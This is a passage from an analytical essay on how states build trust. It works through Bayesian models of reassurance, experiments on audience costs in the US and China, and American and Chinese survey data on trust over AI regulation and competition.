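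The example payoffs show how wide that range is. Suppose the prior is 0.2 on each side and the scale of the first round is a. A trustworthy state that cooperates has an 80 percent chance of losing 2a and a 20 percent chance of gaining a at once and another 2 in the second round, when both sides know they can trust each other. The risk is worth taking if a is below about 0.29. An untrustworthy state that cooperates to deceive also has an 80 percent chance of losing 2a, and it has a 20 percent chance of giving up a now to gain 2 later. Deception isn't worthwhile if a is above about 0.22. The same calculation gives the other rows.

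| Prior on each side | Smallest first round that deters deceivers | Largest first round an honest state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% of the second round | 200% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 29% |
| 0.05 | 5.1% | 5.4% |

In the model, some first step works however low the prior is. In the 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, which Yoder and Haynes quote, Kydd concludes that genuine security seekers can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But the range of first steps that work becomes very narrow as the prior falls. At a prior of 0.05, the two governments would have to find a first agreement worth a little over a twentieth of the main one, and get its value right to within about 5 percent. Governments cannot measure the value of an arms agreement anywhere near that precisely, so deep distrust is a serious obstacle in practice.

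### A laboratory test

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play Kydd's game for money. They told each player their own type and the probability that their partner was trustworthy, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. First-round stakes ranged from 0.2 to 2 times the second-round stakes. Between rounds, players guessed their partner's type, earned 50 cents if they were right, and said how confident they were.

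As first-round stakes rose, untrustworthy players stopped cooperating sooner than trustworthy ones did, as Kydd predicted. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. If about half of all players were trustworthy, cooperation had a likelihood ratio of less than 1.5 at the lowest stakes and nearly 6 at the highest. Even the higher ratio is below the 8 that an observer with a prior of 0.2 needs in the worked example.

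Cooperation was much rarer than the model predicts. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated in the second round most often when first-round stakes were intermediate, but still only just over 40 percent of the time. The payoffs in this experiment put the trust threshold at 1/2, so trustworthy players with a prior of 2/3 had reason to cooperate without any signal, yet their highest cooperation rate was 54 percent. With a prior of 1/3, between 60 and 80 percent of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes.

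Some of this caution cost the players money. When a trustworthy player would have done better by cooperating in the first round, players refused 43 percent of the time. Those who refused also learned less from what they saw. When the partner cooperated, their trust rose by 0.19, compared with 0.25 among players who had cooperated. They also guessed the partner's type correctly less often, 65 percent of the time versus 79 percent. Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people are temperamentally inclined to assume the worst, though they acknowledge that risk aversion may explain part of the caution.

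Students playing for a dollar are weak evidence about how governments behave, and the results could be biased in either direction. Officials may reason more carefully than undergraduates, as Yoder and Haynes acknowledge, but they also have far more to lose. The experiment is more useful for testing the idea that a well-chosen signal makes the prior irrelevant. The players knew the exact payoffs and prior, which no government does, and low initial trust still hindered them.

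### Adding up weak signals

A state that cannot send one strong signal may be able to send several weak ones. If the signals are independent, the observer multiplies their likelihood ratios. Three signals, each with a ratio of 2, together supply the ratio of 8 that a prior of 0.2 requires. Six such signals are enough for a prior of 0.05, and seven meet the requirement of 72 in the disastrous case.

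Signals from one government are seldom independent, so a second signal counts only for what it adds to the first. Suppose that among states that have already made a friendly statement, 90 percent of the trustworthy ones and 75 percent of the untrustworthy ones would make another. The second statement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and the two together have a ratio of 2.4, instead of the 4 they would have if they were independent. If the same official repeats the same pledge at five summits, an observer learns little more than from the first. A pledge, a change in military deployments and the release of technical data together provide more evidence than repeated pledges, because a deceiver would have to arrange each one separately and give something up each time.

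Patient deceivers limit how much evidence friendly acts can supply. If one untrustworthy state in ten would copy every friendly act until the moment when cheating would benefit it most, no series of such acts can supply a likelihood ratio above 10, however long it is. That could be enough for an observer with a prior of 0.2 at ordinary stakes. An observer who fears disaster would need a signal that even a patient deceiver would refuse to send.

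Raising the stakes in steps helps expose deceivers before they can do much harm. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting Small in Project Choice*, model a longer version, in which one party sets the size of a joint project in each period and the other decides whether to cooperate or betray. Only the second party knows how much it would gain from betrayal, and that gain can take any value in a range instead of just two. If a partner behaves well as the project grows, its record shows that no stake so far has been large enough to tempt it to betray. That record is weaker evidence of how it would behave at a much larger stake, so a sudden jump in the gain from cheating would make years of good conduct less reassuring.

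A friendly act can also be hard to interpret because, as Yoder points out, an observer often cannot tell which of a state's goals lies behind it. A government might cooperate on an issue where its aims are modest and still have hostile aims on the issue its rival cares about most. Yoder adds that a rising state may cooperate only because it is still too weak to do otherwise.

### Distrust on both sides

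The formula assumed that a trustworthy rival cooperates, but a trustworthy rival that doubts the observer may refuse. If it would cooperate only 80 percent of the time, the trust threshold in the example rises from 2/3 to 5/6, and an observer with a prior of 0.2 needs a likelihood ratio of 20 instead of 8. If it would cooperate less than two-thirds of the time, no evidence of its good intentions is enough. Even an observer certain that the rival is trustworthy should then refuse to cooperate, because the rival is too likely to refuse out of fear.

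A government in this position can sometimes do more for cooperation by reassuring its rival than by demanding reassurance. How much it will risk in doing so depends on its own prior about the rival. In the example, a trustworthy state that gives its rival a 50 percent chance of being trustworthy will accept a first round up to twice the size of the second. At 20 percent it will accept less than a third. So if a government demands a bold gesture from a rival that deeply distrusts it, even a trustworthy rival would refuse, and the government will then count the refusal as evidence of bad faith.

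Reassurance is also harder when the two sides distrust each other unequally. If one side's prior is 0.5 and the other's is 0.2, their ranges in the table for starting small do not overlap, so no first step with equal stakes can prove that both are honest. The more trusting side has to put more at risk. It expects its rival to respond honestly, so a dishonest government in its place would expect to gain from deception, and only a larger stake would deter it.

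### Whether states can know intentions at all

Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, rejects the premise that great powers can learn enough about each other for reassurance to work. In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a 2015 International Security policy brief, he argues that only the state knows its own plans for using force. Even in an open democracy, only a handful of people know those plans, and they can lie about them.

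Rosato thinks indirect evidence is no better. States rarely cut their arms deeply, because that would leave them exposed. They cannot agree on which weapons are defensive, as happened at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932. Major security institutions have not penalised members that broke the rules. Intentions can also change with a new leader or a shift in power.

The argument applies to regime type as well. Rosato holds that elected leaders can use their authority and privileged information to get around a peaceful public, and that democracies are no more peaceful than other states. An observer who accepted this would have no grounds for giving the democracy a prior of 0.8 and the autocracy 0.3. But Rosato's claim is compatible with the democratic peace, which covers only pairs of democracies. Rosato's main example against trust between like-minded states, the First World War, depends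 on counting Imperial Germany as a liberal power, which many Americans at the time would have disputed.

Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), including Haas, responded to Rosato's case in *Correspondence*. Haas's study of the Reagan years describes American leaders who did become confident about a rival, which shows that leaders can form such judgments, but not that they form them reliably.

Yoder and Haynes object on logical grounds that a rational state cannot always assume the worst, because it cannot ignore a signal that honest states are more likely to send. Evidence may fit both peaceful and hostile intentions and still be four times as likely under one as under the other. Rosato anticipates part of this objection in *Against Optimism*, a chapter of his 2021 book, which addresses the argument that many weak clues can be dependable in combination. The possibility of a patient deceiver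 gives some reason to doubt that argument, since clues that a single strategy can produce together provide little evidence even in combination.

A state needs more certainty before cooperating when it has more to lose. Suppose an observer is 90 percent confident that a rival is trustworthy. At ordinary stakes, cooperating is worth 3.6 on average and refusing 2.9, so a government that insisted on certainty would reject a good agreement. If S, the payoff from cooperating with a rival that defects, is −16, the average value of cooperating falls to 2.0, while refusing is still worth 2.9. A government that refuses in that case may have taken full account of the rival's signals and correctly judged that a one-in-ten chance of disaster is too high.

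## How regime type affects the reading of a signal

An observer who starts out trusting an autocracy less than a democracy may also learn less from what the autocracy does. Suppose the observer whose priors were 0.8 for the democracy and 0.3 for the autocracy sees both governments publish the rules their armed forces follow when they use AI. The observer thinks a trustworthy democracy is three times as likely to do this as an untrustworthy one. For the autocracy, the observer uses a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, because there is no free press to reveal that the army is ignoring the rules. By Bayes' rule, the observer's trust rises to 0.92 for the democracy and 0.39 for the autocracy. With a ratio of 3 for both, trust in the autocracy would have risen to 0.56, so regime type has lowered trust through the likelihood ratio as well as through the prior.

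### Separating the two effects

*Knowing Intentions* (2024), a working paper, divides the signalling advantage democracies may have into two parts. The "perceived signaling capability gap" is the difference in how well observers think democracies and non-democracies can send signals. The "prior belief difference" is the difference in how inherently aggressive they think the two kinds of regime are. The paper tests this model with survey experiments in the United States and China. It argues that people can see democracies as better at signalling even when studies of credibility detect no democratic advantage.

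That could happen with threats. People who think democracies are peaceful start out doubting that a democracy would fight, and this doubt can cancel the extra weight they give to its threats. The figures in the table are invented.

| Signal | Sender | Probability before the signal | Likelihood ratio | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to fight | Democracy | 0.30 | 3.5 | 0.60 |
| Threat to fight | Autocracy | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
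| Promise of restraint | Democracy | 0.70 | 3.5 | 0.89 |
| Promise of restraint | Autocracy | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.60 |

A researcher who compared only the final beliefs about the threats would find no difference between the regimes, because the democracy's peaceful reputation offsets its stronger signal. With promises, both push in the same direction, so the final beliefs differ widely. Democracies may therefore have an advantage in reassurance even if an experiment finds none in threats.

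The same reasoning can count against a democracy. A Chinese observer who considers the United States aggressive would readily believe an American threat and doubt an American promise, even if they accepted that elections constrain American presidents.

### Whether democratic leaders pay more for backing down

Scholars who expect democracies to send stronger signals usually point to audience costs, the penalties leaders face at home for going back on a public threat or promise. A leader who would lose support by backing down has a reason not to bluff, so a rival should take that leader's public threats seriously. Because voters can remove a democratic leader, many scholars expected democracies to have the advantage in crises.

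The historical evidence that democracies make more credible threats is weak. *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (Downes and Sechser, 2012) re-examined the most commonly used data sets and found few threats of any sort in them, let alone successful democratic ones. The data sets also did not properly measure whether threats had worked. Crisis records could understate the democratic advantage, though, because a rival may give way before any crisis begins if it believes the democracy it faces.

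Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that contrasting democracies with autocracies understates how easily some autocrats can lose office. In her account, a leader faces audience costs if the people who can remove the leader dislike seeing a threat abandoned and foreigners can tell that the leader is at risk. Those people need not be voters. Senior Soviet officials ousted Khrushchev in 1964, once they were sure of the secret police's support, and nearly all of them kept their posts. The main exceptions among autocracies are personalist regimes, where the leader controls the security services and can punish plotters before they organise. When Weeks separated these and a few other types from the rest, she found that democracies signalled resolve no better than most autocracies.

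Single-party states such as China were among the autocracies that seemed most able to generate audience costs, but that is less certain now. Myrick and Wang (2024) note in *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry* that political power in China has become more concentrated under President Xi Jinping. If Xi's colleagues can no longer threaten his position, foreigners have less reason to think his public commitments bind him.

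The Chinese public might still punish its government for making an empty threat. Li and Chen (2018) surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults in three waves for *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*. In 2014, 3,261 of them read a scenario that Michael Tomz had used in the United States. In it, one country had invaded another, and the Chinese government either stayed out or threatened to push the invader back and then did nothing.

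Chinese respondents' disapproval was 12 points higher after the empty threat than after staying out, compared with 16 points in the American experiment. The difference between the countries grew when the government went further before retreating. If soldiers had died, this penalty was 32 points in the American experiment and 13 in the Chinese one. If the Chinese government had displayed or used force without losing anyone, the penalty was about 7 points, less than for a verbal threat alone. Li and Chen suspect that respondents gave the government some credit for showing strength.

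Weeks's argument relies on insiders who can remove a leader, but Communist Party members in the sample punished empty threats by only 6 points, compared with 11 for other respondents. Chance could explain that gap, and ordinary party members can't remove Xi. In the survey's first wave, about three-quarters of those who disapproved said they would write or forward posts online, and about a quarter said they would do nothing. People may not do what they say in a survey, although the government does watch social media for signs of unrest.

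### Whether the other side notices

An audience cost makes a signal credible only if the rival knows about it. Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba on television, which should have made backing down politically damaging for him. But Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) point out in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* that historians have found little sign that Khrushchev took American domestic politics seriously.

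In October 2025, the researchers tested perceptions directly with 1,404 Americans. Respondents read that "Country A" was in a dispute with the United States over an American base in a neighbouring country. Country A either made no threat or threatened to remove the base by force. In either case, it did not attack. The researchers randomly varied whether a dictator or an elected government led Country A, as well as the country's region, military strength, motives and interests. They then asked whether Country A's people would approve of how their leader had handled the dispute.

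Respondents expected approval to be 28.6 points lower after an empty threat, so they noticed the penalty. They expected a drop of 27.1 points in the democracy and 30.0 in the dictatorship, a difference that chance could easily explain. Threats from the two were also about equally credible, raising the share of respondents who thought an attack likely by 21.8 points for the democracy and 23.7 for the dictatorship.

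These results are evidence against a large perceived capability gap, at least among Americans judging threats. A moderate gap is still possible, because the margin of error allows for a democratic advantage of about 7 points in expected disapproval. The question also covered only disapproval, which is one part of an audience cost. Respondents may have thought that people in a dictatorship would disapprove just as much but could do less about it. If they did, it did not make the dictator's threat noticeably less credible to them.

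Myrick and Wang studied partisan hostility, a feature of American democracy that could weaken its signals. In March 2022 they surveyed 2,046 Chinese adults, half of whom first saw four screens of text and pictures about American polarisation, adapted from the *People's Daily*. This material did not change how strong, how active abroad or how assertive towards China respondents expected the United States to be. It also did not make them less sure of their forecasts, in which their average confidence was 75 to 80 out of 100.

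The researchers also compared how eight rival governments, including China's, treated the United States and other countries before and after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The rivals became more hostile to the United States, but mostly in words, and the change lasted no more than two weeks.

Neither result shows that Chinese observers think a divided United States will keep its agreements. The survey measured perceptions of strength and assertiveness, and a country can be predictably assertive even if its agreements lapse whenever a different political party takes power. Myrick and Wang warn that polarisation can endanger American commitments to allies and make agreements with adversaries harder to reach. Their respondents may also have had little reason to connect polarisation with China policy, because the two American parties largely agreed on it.

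### From threats to promises of restraint

Most of this evidence concerns threats, but reassurance depends on promises. Backing down from a threat makes a leader look weak, while breaking a promise of restraint may make the leader look strong.

In their third wave, in May 2015, Li and Chen did test a promise, telling 2,114 people about a United Nations peacekeeping mission to a war zone. Disapproval was 7.3 points higher when China promised troops and sent none than when it stayed out from the start, and 10 points higher when it sent troops but withdrew them midway. Keeping the promise did not raise disapproval. Of the people who explained why they disapproved of backing out, 62 percent mentioned damage to China's international reputation and credibility.

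This is evidence that a Chinese audience cares about broken promises as well as empty threats. But the promise was to *do* something, and breaking it meant doing less than promised. A government that breaks a promise not to build a weapon does more than it promised, and a nationalist public may welcome that.

*Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), a survey experiment on Americans by Jack Levy and colleagues, came closer to testing promises of restraint. The president either threatened to intervene in a conflict and stayed out, or promised to stay out and then intervened. The president lost support both ways, but more for abandoning the threat. Breaking a promise of restraint therefore also carries a penalty, but results on threats probably overstate its size. The smaller penalty that Chinese respondents imposed after a display of force suggests that the same could be true in China. Testing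 promises of restraint directly there would be more useful than running another experiment on threats.

A public can also punish only the breaches it hears about. Everyone can see whether a country has carried out a threat to seize a base, so a free press had nothing to reveal in the experiments on threats. But a government that promised not to train a military AI system and then trained it in secret could escape any penalty. A democracy's openness helps only as far as journalists, legislators and courts can see into the programme, and democracies keep many weapons programmes secret too.

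Governments can sometimes reduce the public penalty for backing down by describing it as a victory. In an experiment during the US-China trade war, a team that included a University of Hong Kong researcher found descriptions that reduced this penalty for the Chinese government. If the United States used the same descriptions, it could undermine the Chinese effort, even when the United States was the one backing down. An American president who presents an AI agreement at home as a win over China might therefore make the agreement harder for Beijing to keep.

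Accusations of bad faith reach audiences on both sides. American rhetoric accusing China of breaking its trade promises prompted Tanja Schweinberger to run survey experiments with 4,181 people in the United States and China. She concluded that such rhetoric has important consequences for attitudes towards trade cooperation. Leaders who expect to need a rival's promises later therefore have some reason to be careful about calling its earlier promises worthless.

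### Observers who expect bad faith

A costly signal can fail to persuade. In an earlier experiment by Kai Quek, which Takei and colleagues describe, players with more resolve were more willing to pay to send a signal, but the payment did not change what the receivers believed.

The political scientist Ole Holsti described an extreme form of this in a 1962 study of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. Dulles tended to attribute friendlier Soviet behaviour to weakness rather than to better intentions. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, he supposed that the Soviet economy needed the workers, and said he would rather have the men on guard duty than making atomic bombs. Holsti called this the "inherent bad faith" model. Someone who holds it treats hostile acts as proof of hostility and gives friendly acts a likelihood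 ratio of about 1, because a hostile but weak state would also make friendly gestures.

Dulles's suspicion depended partly on the Soviet regime, since he distinguished the Communist leadership from the Russian people. His reading of the troop cut had some basis, because Khrushchev did want to save money and rely more on nuclear weapons. Dulles's mistake, if he made one, was to have such an explanation ready for every friendly act, so that no Soviet conduct could have changed his mind.

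Ordinary people show a milder version of this. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on how the American public reacted to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals were most likely to change the beliefs of people who needed reassurance least, so the signals drove opinions further apart. The paper attributes this to motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept information that fits one's outlook and dismiss the rest.

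Part of that pattern could arise without bias. Suppose two people both give a signal a likelihood ratio of 4. One starts at a probability of 0.5 and moves to 0.8, a rise of 30 points, while the other starts at 0.05 and moves to 0.17, a rise of 12. The gap between them widens from 45 points to 63, though both followed Bayes' rule. A researcher has to compare the changes in odds to show that the sceptic has discounted the signal.

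*Quick on the Draw* (2022) offers more direct evidence of discounting, from a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans. Respondents took it as a credible sign of aggression when another state mobilised a small part of its army, but did not consider it conciliatory when the state removed even a large part. Seok Joon Kim argues that China's growing power and the uncertainty about its plans allow Americans to interpret its signals subjectively in this way, whatever its true intentions are.

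One suggested remedy is perspective-taking, or asking people to imagine the situation from the rival's side. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, tested it with parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. Its effect depended on what people already believed about the other country, and it could make matters worse as well as better. This may be because people who consider a rival hostile imagine a hostile plan when they take its perspective. Abbe (2026), in a monograph for American policymakers on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also warns that perspective-taking carries risks.

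In separate research on the US-China security dilemma, Bell and Quek prompted respondents to consider other factors: economic interdependence, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, and how each side's fears increase the other's. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat.

Officials may be harder to persuade than survey respondents, because they work in groups and often represent powerful states. In a large experiment by Kertzer and co-authors, groups initially judged an adversary more resolved than individuals did, then revised their judgment less after receiving new information. *The Damocles Delusion*, which includes experiments in the United States and China, finds that feeling that their state is powerful makes people rely more on gut feeling and prior beliefs, which leads them to overestimate threats. Both findings suggest that first impressions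 could matter a good deal in Washington and Beijing.

These studies of suspicious observers do not isolate the effect of regime type, because they did not vary it at random as Takei and colleagues did. Iran was an autocracy whichever signal respondents read about, and Americans and Chinese already know how the other country is governed. The studies show that people discount signals from states they distrust, and regime type is one of several plausible sources of that distrust.

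### What discounting costs the sender

Suppose a hostile observer treats each likelihood ratio as its square root, so that a ratio of 9 moves the observer only as much as a ratio of 3 should. With a prior of 0.2 and the ordinary stakes of the earlier example, an observer who weighs evidence correctly needs a ratio of 8 before cooperating, while the hostile observer needs 64.

| Prior | Ratio needed if the observer counts it in full | Ratio needed if the observer counts only its square root |
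|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 4.7 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 64 |
| 0.05 | 38 | 1,444 |

The discount raises the required ratio most when the prior is already low. At a prior of 0.5 the sender must supply twice the ratio, but at 0.05 it must supply 38 times as much. A ratio of 64 is very hard to reach with one act. If 80 percent of trustworthy states would send the signal, no more than 1.25 percent of untrustworthy states could send it. If an observer thinks there is at least a 2 percent chance that an untrustworthy state would send any given signal, no single signal can reach a ratio of 64.

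Sending several independent signals partly solves the problem. Three signals with a ratio of 2 each would satisfy the unbiased observer, but the hostile observer counts each as about 1.4 and needs six. Discounting by the square root therefore squares the ratio a single signal needs but only doubles the number of weaker signals. This favours a long series of independent steps over one grand gesture.

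The square root is only an example. Yoder and Haynes's laboratory game gives a rough idea of how much real people discount. Seeing a partner cooperate raised trust by 0.19 among the wary players, who had held back, and by 0.25 among the cooperative ones. For a player whose trust started at 0.5, these increases correspond to likelihood ratios of about 2.2 and 3.1. The wary players behaved as if they had raised the cooperative players' ratio to a power of about 0.7, where 1 means no discount and 0.5 is the square root. Starting levels of 1/3 and 2/3 give powers of about 0.75 and 0.6.

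At that rate, a required ratio of 8 becomes between 16 and 30. The calculation uses average changes and treats the cooperative players as the standard, though they may have been too trusting or too cautious themselves. The wary players guessed their partners' types less accurately, which suggests that the error was mostly theirs. Practice did not correct the error, as behaviour barely changed over sessions of 24 to 43 games. Caution also lowered expected earnings. When the prior was 2/3 and first-round stakes were 60 percent of the second round's, a trustworthy player who cooperated at the start could expect 91 cents, and one who refused could expect 65.

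### When discounting is sound

Observers should give little weight to a signal that an untrustworthy state could send without giving up much. Players in the same experiment did this fairly well, since a partner's cooperation raised their trust more when the first-round stakes were higher. So most of them responded to how much their partner gave up by cooperating, even if some responded too weakly.

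Doubt about whether an act really happened is another good reason to discount a signal. Suppose 80 percent of trustworthy states and 10 percent of untrustworthy ones would dismantle a weapons programme, so that the act is 8 times as likely from a trustworthy state. If a fifth of the remaining untrustworthy states could fake the dismantling, 28 percent of untrustworthy states would appear to have done it, and the ratio would fall to about 2.9. A prejudiced observer who discounts the signal by taking the square root of 8 gets nearly the same figure, 2.8, so an outsider would struggle to tell prejudice from careful reasoning by the result.

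Inspection would distinguish the careful observer from the prejudiced one. Once inspectors could rule out a fake, the careful observer would again count the act as 8, while the prejudiced one would still count it as 2.8. So an American official who doubts a Chinese declaration because nobody can check it should be able to name a check that would remove the doubt, as should a Chinese official who doubts an American declaration for the same reason.

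Observers sometimes discount a signal twice for the same reason. Someone who argues that "autocracies are untrustworthy, so this promise from an autocracy means nothing" uses regime type to lower both the prior and the likelihood ratio. The ratio compares how trustworthy and untrustworthy autocracies would behave, so it should not depend on how many autocracies are trustworthy. Fear of being cheated should likewise affect only the trust threshold. An observer who demands stronger evidence because betrayal would be disastrous should not also treat the evidence as weaker because of that danger.

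The uneven treatment of friendly and hostile acts in *Quick on the Draw* is harder to judge. A withdrawal may be weaker evidence than a mobilisation, because a state can send the withdrawn troops back. But a state can also send mobilised troops home, and a defensive state might mobilise out of fear. Observers who allow for deception when a rival withdraws should therefore also allow for fear when it mobilises.

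Elections give observers a sound reason to doubt a democracy's promises even when they trust the leader who makes them. Suppose an American president makes a promise about military AI that convinces a Chinese official, who now gives the president a 0.9 probability of being trustworthy. The promise is meant to last ten years, and the official sees an even chance that a successor will be the one deciding whether to keep it when it matters most. If the official gives that successor a 0.3 probability of being trustworthy, the probability that whoever decides will be trustworthy is only 0.6, below the threshold of 2/3 in the earlier example.

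## What Americans and Chinese believe about each other on AI

No published poll seems to measure either side's prior directly. Pollsters would need to ask Americans how likely China would be to keep an AI agreement if the United States kept it too, and ask people in China the same about the United States. Instead, they usually ask whether people like or fear the other country, and occasionally whether they trust it with AI.

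### American opinion of China

The closest survey question is about regulation. According to *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, a chapter of Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), 13 percent of Americans in spring 2025 trusted China to regulate AI effectively and 76 percent did not. About as many trusted the European Union (43 percent) as trusted their own country (44 percent).

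The gap between the EU and China fits a regime-based prior, but it could also reflect alliances, since most EU members are American allies. The word "effectively" makes the answers harder to interpret, because a respondent could think Beijing able to control its AI companies and still expect it to use AI against the United States.

Answers from other countries suggest that a country's relations with China matter a good deal to whether its people trust China on AI. In South Africa and Indonesia, more people trusted China to regulate AI than distrusted it, while only 7 percent of Japanese trusted it. All three countries hold competitive elections, but Japan has a territorial dispute and a bitter wartime history with China.

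Americans' answers to broader questions about China are less uniform. *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026) uses Pew surveys of 8,512 adults in January 2026 and 3,507 in March. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) uses a July survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank.

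| Question to Americans | Friendlier answer | Warier answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is China a partner, competitor or enemy of the US? | Partner 10%, competitor 60% | Enemy 28% | Silver and Clancy |
| Should the US cooperate with China or limit its power? | Cooperate 57% | Limit 40% | Kafura |
| What is your opinion of China? | Favourable 27% | Unfavourable 71% | Silver and Clancy |
| Will Xi Jinping do the right thing in world affairs? | Confident 17% | Not confident 71% | Silver and Clancy |
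| Do you trust China to regulate AI effectively? | Trust 13% | Do not trust 76% | Pew Research Center |

Between 28 and 76 percent of Americans gave the warier answer, depending on the question, so no single question can stand in for the prior. Even if everyone who views China favourably wants cooperation, the figures imply that roughly three Americans in ten view China unfavourably and still want to cooperate with it. In YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026), 28 percent still called China an enemy in late November, although YouGov offered different answer choices and another 32 percent picked "unfriendly".

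American opinion of China has changed far more than China's regime. Favourable views fell from 52 percent in 2011 to 14 percent in 2023, then nearly doubled by 2026. Pew's move from telephone to online surveys exaggerates the fall, since in spring 2020 the telephone survey gave 27 percent and the online survey 19 percent. Some of the remaining fall could reflect greater repression and the concentration of power under Xi. But China did not liberalise between 2023 and 2026, so its regime cannot explain the recovery.

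The latest gains came mostly from Democrats. The share with a favourable view of China rose from 26 to 34 percent in a year among Democrats, and from 16 to 18 percent among Republicans. Kafura found that 63 percent of Republicans who support Trump's MAGA movement still want to limit China's power, even though Trump has moved towards engagement. That gives Trump the advantage Goldfien thinks hawks have when they propose peace, but it also gives Beijing a reason to wonder how long the policy will outlast him.

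Americans distinguish China's rulers from its people. *Survey of American Public Opinion on China* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chicago Council and Brookings Institution survey of 1,022 adults in September and October 2026. EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* reports that supporters of both parties viewed the Communist Party and government negatively and the Chinese people favourably. This could reflect an objection to autocracy or anger at what the government does abroad. Chinese respondents make the same distinction about the United States, even though its government is elected. In 2024, the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing found that their negative attitudes were directed at the American government, not at ordinary people.

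### American opinion of the AI race

Threat perception also depends on capability, and many Americans rate China's AI capability highly. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI and 12 percent thought the United States was. Another 18 percent thought they were level, and 33 percent weren't sure. Patell and Guest, by contrast, credit the United States with several advantages in AI development. Americans who believe their country is behind may see an agreement to slow down as a way to lock in China's lead or to avoid losing, but Pew did not ask which.

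Americans weigh their fear of China against their fear of AI. In the Chicago Council's July survey, 41 percent called China's territorial ambitions a critical threat and 51 percent said the same of AI, according to El Baz and Bach (2026), in *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks*. In a September poll by Politico, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents were split on slowing down if that meant falling behind, a finding Goddard (2026) quotes in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. Registered voters leaned more clearly towards caution in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. When forced to choose, most preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead.

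In the earlier model, people who think an unrestrained race could kill everyone give mutual refusal a very low payoff, which lowers the trust threshold. They could therefore favour an agreement with China even if they trust it no more than others do. However, both polls asked about slowing down unilaterally, not about an agreement under which China also slows. Support for such an agreement would depend on whether respondents believed China would comply.

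An experiment could measure that belief, though nobody seems to have published one. Researchers would describe the same AI agreement to every respondent, randomly identify the partner as China, India, France or an unnamed autocracy, and ask how likely the partner was to comply. Comparing the answers for China and the unnamed autocracy would show how much of the doubt is about China in particular.

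### Chinese opinion of the United States

The Center for International Security and Strategy's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) reports an online survey of 2,000 adults in mainland China, conducted in July and September 2025. Asked which statements about American strategy they agreed with, 78.84 percent chose "attempting to contain China's development and rise". Only 14.88 percent thought the United States hoped to cooperate for common prosperity. This question comes closer to measuring a prior on trustworthiness than any of the American questions in the table, because it concerns what the other side wants. It still doesn't measure one, since a state that wants to contain a rival might keep an agreement that also protects itself.

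Another survey, by the Carter Center and Emory University, reached 2,506 Chinese adults between October 2025 and January 2026. *Threat and Opportunity* reports that 73 percent agreed that the United States threatened China's national security, up from 61 percent in a smaller pilot in summer 2025. When asked what the threat was, those who agreed named Taiwan most often, at 83 percent, followed by international economics and trade at 80 percent. Only 31 percent of them, or about 23 percent of the whole sample, named American political values such as democracy and human rights.

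The Tsinghua survey had similar results. When respondents chose the most important factor in relations with the United States, 51.95 percent chose economic interests and 28.30 percent chose ideological differences. Chinese respondents may give answers they think the authorities want, but the authorities warn about Western political values, so that pressure should have raised the share choosing ideological differences. This makes it more believable that most ordinary Chinese do not object mainly to American democracy.

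The Tsinghua researchers also asked how threatening various dangers were to China, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Danger | Average rating | Share rating it high or very high |
|---|---|---|
| US-China strategic competition | 3.60 | 60% |
| Technological blockade and decoupling against China | 3.28 | 44% |
| AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | 34% |
| Uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI | 2.86 | 30% |

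Chinese respondents worried more about being denied technology than about losing control of it. An American proposal that deals only with loss of control would not address their larger worry, and might look like another way of holding China back. The survey predates most of 2026, and opinion could have changed considerably since then because the technology is changing so fast.

Chinese opinion of the United States can also shift. Before asking about the United States, the researchers gave some respondents trade news with a positive, neutral or negative tone. Those who read nothing rated the United States 40.67 out of 100. The average was 48.05 after positive reports, 49.82 after neutral ones and 35.27 after negative ones. Oddly, neutral reports raised ratings slightly more than positive ones. A few paragraphs of news shifted opinion of even a very familiar rival, but ratings taken minutes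 later are weak evidence of how long the shift lasts.

Chinese respondents can distrust the United States and still want to deal with it. In the Carter Center survey, 68 percent saw common interests in technological innovation and 71 percent in global security, but only 29 percent saw them in education. In an earlier survey, from spring 2025, only 17 percent regarded the United States as a friend, yet respondents wanted Beijing to mix cooperation with containment, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*.

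American specialists know that China distrusts the United States. None of the 79 former officials and China experts who answered *Surveying the Experts*, a December 2025 survey by the think tank CSIS, thought China viewed the United States as a close partner. So even an American who trusts China's intentions may expect it to refuse cooperation out of fear.

### The American case that autocracy makes AI more dangerous

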